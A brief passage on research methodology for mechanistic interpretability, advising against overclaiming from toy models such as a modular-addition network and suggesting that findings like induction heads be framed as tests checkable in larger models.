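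People who use toy models as research tools advise claiming only what the evidence supports, so a result about a network that adds modulo 113 should not be presented as a finding about how language models reason. These researchers also recommend choosing a network simple enough to examine completely, since that is the main advantage of a small network.

The history of induction heads also suggests defining a finding so that others can test for it in a model too large to fully reverse-engineer. Someone who discovers a mechanism in a two-layer network could publish the test with the discovery and name the large model that should pass it.
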